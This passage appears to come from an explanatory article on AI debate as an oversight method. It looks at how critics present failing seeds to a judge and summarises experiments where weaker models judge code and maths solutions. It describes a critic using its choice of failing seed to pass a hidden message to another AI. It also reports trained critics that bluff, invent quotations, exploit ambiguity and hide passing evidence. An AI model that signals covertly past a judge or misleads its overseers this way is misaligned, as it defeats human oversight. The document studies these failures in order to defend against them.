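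Their appendix has an example closer to seed search. A program must find any one marked entry in a long list. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and a hidden fact determines which half. A program that returns a marked entry at random always gives a correct answer, but the half it comes from correctly indicates the hidden fact three times out of four. A program that deliberately favours one half could reveal more while still giving only correct answers.

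A critic that has found several real failures can also choose which one to show the judge. Suppose it finds bugs in 40 functions and presents one from a particular engineer's code. That bug proves the existence claim, but the judge may conclude that this engineer's work is the problem. In a similar example from Holland and colleagues, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

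A critic's choice of which failing seed to present can carry a message to another AI system that reads the debate. Picking one of 1,024 failing seeds, for example, can send ten bits. The theorems cover shifted probabilities, not choices among failing runs, so they don't measure how much a critic could convey this way. The proposed check wouldn't prevent this, because a real failure contains no error to detect.

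The debaters could agree that the critic must report the lowest failing seed for its chosen input. The defender could then object by producing a lower failing seed. Restricting which bug the critic reports is harder, so the judge shouldn't treat that choice as evidence of where most of the bugs are or how serious they are.

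## How debaters switch between the two claims, and what judges do

A debater can mislead a judge by using a real run as evidence for the wrong claim. A critic benefits if the judge takes proof that a bug exists as evidence that it is common, while a defender benefits if a long list of passing runs seems to outweigh a crash in deciding whether the bug exists.

### Moves that change the claim

Suppose a critic shows that `pick` crashes on a ten-item list with seed 2, and adds, "So nobody can rely on this function." The crash is real, but the conclusion depends on how often `pick` fails. The judge's best reply is, "I accept that there's a bug. If you also want to argue that it's common, name an input and a failure rate, and I'll test them on seeds I draw myself." On that list, a hundred fresh seeds would produce about five crashes. The two sides might still disagree about whether a measured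 failure rate of 5% is tolerable.

The defender can make the opposite move. Suppose a shop's program creates discount codes in batches of 20, each code a random string of six capital letters and digits. The agreed property is that no batch ever contains the same code twice, but the program doesn't check for repeats. The critic finds a seed that produces one, and the defender answers, "I've run a million other batches without a single repeat." The judge should reply that one repeat disproves the agreed property, so the defender has lost on that claim, and that "repeats are rare" is a different claim.

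The million passing runs show that repeats are rare. If the defender chose the seeds at random and reported every result, the judge can be 95% confident that fewer than three batches in a million contain a repeat. But the runs are almost no evidence against the bug, because a program with this bug would pass a million runs 92% of the time. There are about 2.2 billion possible codes and 190 pairs of codes in a batch, so only about one batch in 11 million would contain a repeat.

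Either side can also change its claim after seeing the results. Suppose the critic claims that `pick` crashes on at least 2% of the shop's searches, and both sides agree that this requires at least 11 failures in 1,000 fresh runs. Only four runs fail, and the critic responds that the reported bug is real. The judge should reply that nobody denied the bug was real, and that four failures fall short of the 11 needed to support the 2% claim.

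A defender might first claim that `pick` works on any list with at least one item. After it crashes on a one-item list, the defender says, "Obviously I meant lists of a realistic length." The judge replies, "Your claim covered this list, so the crash disproves it. You can defend a narrower claim next."

Vague wording makes it easier to restate a claim. Kenton and colleagues found that critics trained to win debates about mathematics learned to quibble over ambiguities, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real or could be complex. This rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes but sometimes won a few. Both sides should write down the claim before anyone shows a run.

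A critic can also present a false alarm from a statistical test as a counterexample. Suppose a function simulates 100 flips of a fair coin, and its test requires between 40 and 60 heads. The critic offers a seed that gives 38 heads every time it is replayed. The judge should ask whether a perfect coin could do that. It could, because a fair coin fails this test about 3.5% of the time. One seed therefore doesn't settle the question, but the judge can draw a thousand seeds and check whether the number of failures is close to the 35 expected from a fair coin.

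The same question stops a defender from dismissing a real bug as bad luck. A correct version of `pick` would never crash on a permitted list, whatever the seed.

### How serious a real failure is

A judge should decide whether a bug exists before considering how serious it is, and give two separate answers. Otherwise the judge may take an argument that the bug hardly matters as showing that there is no bug, or take evidence of a bug as showing that the program is dangerous.

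Severity depends on how much harm one failure does, and on who picks the input and the seed when the program is in use. The choice of who picks also determines which of the earlier claims matters most:

| Who picks in real use | What measures the risk |
|---|---|
| An attacker picks both the input and the seed | Whether any failing combination exists |
| An attacker picks the input, and chance picks the seed | The failure rate on the worst input, times the number of attempts |
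| Chance picks both | The average failure rate, times the number of runs |

Suppose an online game lets players type in a seed to generate a map, and one seed in a billion crashes the server. A player who has a copy of the map generator and can test a million seeds a second will find a failing one in about 17 minutes, on average. The player can then crash the server at will, so for this program a one-in-a-billion failure is as serious as one that happens every time.

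If the server draws each seed at random instead, the rate matters. A game that generates 10 million maps a day would crash 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.01 times a day, or about once every 100 days, while one that generates a thousand a day would crash about once every 2,700 years.

Some programs fall between these cases. If a program takes its seed from the clock, an attacker can't enter a seed directly but may be able to get the one they want by timing a request. With `pick`, a customer who can't influence the seed can still search for something that only one product matches, and then the crash rate is 50%. Multiplying the rate by the number of runs gives only an average. If every copy of a program starts from the same built-in seed, either all of them will fail or none will.

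The harm from each failure also needs its own argument. A crash every 100 days may not matter if the server restarts in a second, but one corrupted payment record every 100 days could be a serious problem.

### Debates over code, logic and mathematics

No published experiment appears to have tested seed search inside a debate. The closest evidence is in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which extends its experiments on code and logic to mathematics. A strong model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model acts as critic and decides whether to agree. After they exchange rebuttals, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

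The main comparison is with consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution and there is no critic. In other conditions, the judge saw only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

The code problems came from programming competitions, and the mathematics problems were olympiad-level. The logic problems were ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. On logic, the researchers paired Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. On code and mathematics, they used three pairs of open models.

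They scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 combines two things: how many of the solutions a judge labels correct really are correct, and how many of the correct solutions it finds. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for wrong solutions, and a perfect judge gets 1. These are the results on code:

| Debater and judge | Full debate | Solution and critic's opening | Consultancy | Solution only |
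|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly helped only the first pair, mostly because the judge rejected more bad code. According to the team's preprint, the judge accepted wrong solutions in 16.0% of all verdicts under consultancy and 8.7% under debate, while it rejected correct solutions in about 3.5% under both.

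Across the three subjects, debate beat consultancy in five of eight comparisons and made no clear difference in the other three. But consultancy was sometimes a weak baseline. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the solution.

The judges' recall, the share of cases they identified correctly, was much lower when the critic was wrong than when the critic was right. It fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly just accepted the critic's view, although the prompt told them to check the solution for themselves.

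In the two pairs that gained nothing on code, the judge often summarised the arguments instead of checking them. In a sample of correct verdicts, Qwen3-4B did some checking itself in 61–67% of cases without a critic and 25–53% with one. Qwen3.5-35B did so in at least 94% of cases, with or without a critic. But its low recall when the critic was wrong suggests it may often have checked only what the critic pointed to.

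One transcript in the preprint shows how a judge can miss a valid counterexample. A program printed 4 for the input 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the code had a special case for 0 and would print 1, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The code had no such special case, and running it on that input would have shown the error.

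Critics also made things up. On code, they objected to a correct solution in 3–11% of debates, and in the pairings that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, 65–85% of those objections rested on a faulty step-by-step account of what the program did. In one case, the critic left out a line that updated a counter and concluded that the program printed −1, when it printed the correct answer, 3. The critic repeated this account after the proposer pointed out the missing line.

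### Whether rebuttals help

Rebuttals made little difference. For the pairs that benefited from debate on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. For the weakest pair on code, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without improving overall quality.

Kenton and colleagues found an exception when they trained models through debate. Letting the solver reply to the critic didn't help their standard judge, but it did help a weakened one that had no hidden reasoning and had to answer in under 50 words. Without the reply, critics facing this judge learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. The reply made the judge focus more on the mathematics, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

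### Objections to the result

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected in a comment that macro-F1 might favour debate. Even a judge who is guessing scores higher on it by giving a balanced mix of verdicts. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Since judges accept more solutions under consultancy, debate could score higher without helping judges tell good code from bad.

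In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated how much this could matter for the first pair on code. The judge accepted 79.0% of solutions under debate and 86.4% under consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.011, but the actual difference was 0.141. Accuracy also rose by 7.6 percentage points. This answers the objection for that pair. Debate also scored higher in all five comparisons where macro-F1 improved, on a measure that gives every random judge a score of zero.

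Michael also objected, more convincingly, that the critic had little reason to mislead the judge, because it could agree with the proposer and the rules penalised it for objecting to a correct solution. He thought this was closer to a grading aid than to an adversarial debate. The team accepted the description and said it wanted to train models under both kinds of rules. Until someone does that with code, these results can't show how well a judge would cope with a critic that searches for misleading evidence.

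The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its instructions. In the preprint by Elasky and colleagues, a simpler judge prompt cut debate's advantage on code for the first pair from 0.140 to 0.073. Using the 122B model as the judge with the original prompt cut it to 0.033. Both changes together cut it to 0.019, too small to distinguish from chance. In each case consultancy scores rose while debate scores hardly changed, so a better judge needed the critic less.

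The original prompt required the judge to trace an example through the code and to reject a solution only if it had a concrete failing input. This seems to have encouraged some judges to invent a failing input. In one debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for overwriting the last item in a list, even though the line just above the supposed bug prevented that.

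The researchers acknowledge that they tested only problems with answers a program can check, always took the critic and judge from the same company's models, and didn't train any model on the judges' verdicts. Two models from one company may share blind spots, so a judge from another company might catch errors that these judges missed.

### Earlier code debates

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates on logic puzzles and a cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one format, two copies of GPT-5-mini each proposed a solution and GPT-5-nano judged them. On the Python tasks, the judge accepted wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions.

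They first blamed the judge, which seemed to decide as though one of two confident debaters must be right. In a later preprint, they put more of the blame on the benchmark. An automated review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 original tasks, including tests that rejected valid solutions. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both ends, but the test required nine entries for 1 to 10 January. If a judge accepted a valid ten-entry solution, the benchmark counted the judge as wrong.

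A critic can exploit a faulty test by truthfully saying that a good program will fail it, and the failure will recur whenever the judge runs the test. BigCodeBench's maintainers also list missing random-state setup among its known problems, so some tests may give different results on different runs.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an older project at New York University that tried debates with human judges who had never programmed. Each judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. The judges could use a search engine but rarely did. In each of two small pilots, they got eight out of ten debates right. With consultancies, they got all ten right in one pilot and nine out of ten in the other.

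The team dropped the project because its models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, couldn't argue convincingly for wrong answers to easy questions, and both sides made too many mistakes on hard ones. In its write-up, the team doesn't treat this as evidence against debate, because a fair test needs a debater that can fool the judge. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same short function. Its output was 222, not 22, which running it would have shown immediately.

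### What this suggests for seed evidence

We can only infer what these experiments imply about failing seeds. The judges reasoned through code without running it, and many of their worst errors were about what a program would print. A judge who can replay a run should avoid those errors, so existence claims should be easier to judge than these results suggest. Guo and colleagues found that weak reviewers improved when they received test results, which suggests the same thing.

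Replay could make a judge easier to mislead about rate claims, though. When the critic says that a program often fails and offers a failing seed, the judge can run that seed, see the failure and feel that the critic's case has passed a check. In the code experiments, for 35–70% of the wrong solutions that judges accepted, the judge had tried only the test cases a debater supplied. A judge who replays only the critic's seeds makes the same mistake. Telling a judge to "verify the claim" is therefore too vague, and the instructions should require fresh seeds for any claim about frequency.

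Telling the critic to be fair probably won't be enough either. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but rewarded them whenever the judge rejected a solution. Late in training, these critics rarely conceded and behaved the same way as critics with openly adversarial instructions. A critic trained to win code reviews would have a similar reason to hide its passing seeds.

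Adding more AI judges may not help. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven models, with voting and with discussion, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. When the models on a panel were all alike, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did. A few dozen fresh runs will usually cost less than a panel and be easier to interpret.

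For existence claims, one statement from the critic and one replay may be enough, since rebuttals added little in most of these experiments. But the defender should have a chance to reply if the specification might forbid the input or the test might be wrong.

### A decision procedure for the judge

1. **Fix the claim.** Have both sides agree on the code version, the property, the permitted inputs and seeds, and whether the claim is that a failure exists or that failures happen at a stated rate. If either side changes the claim later, rule on the original one first.
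2. **Replay the run.** Use a clean process and the critic's exact input and seed. If the failure doesn't recur, give it no weight until the critic supplies whatever is missing.
3. **Ask whether a correct program could do this.** If it couldn't, and the specification permits the input and seed, accept the counterexample, however many other runs pass. If a correct program could do this by bad luck, treat the result as a question about rates.
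4. **For a claim about rates, draw fresh seeds.** Set aside the runs that the debaters chose to show. Agree on the number of runs and the threshold, freeze the code, and only then draw the seeds. Draw the inputs at random too, unless the claim concerns one input that the critic chose.
5. **Judge severity separately.** Ask who picks the input and the seed in real use, how many runs there will be, and how much harm one failure does.

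If the budget runs out before step 4 gives a clear answer, the judge can still rule that the bug exists and leave its frequency undecided.
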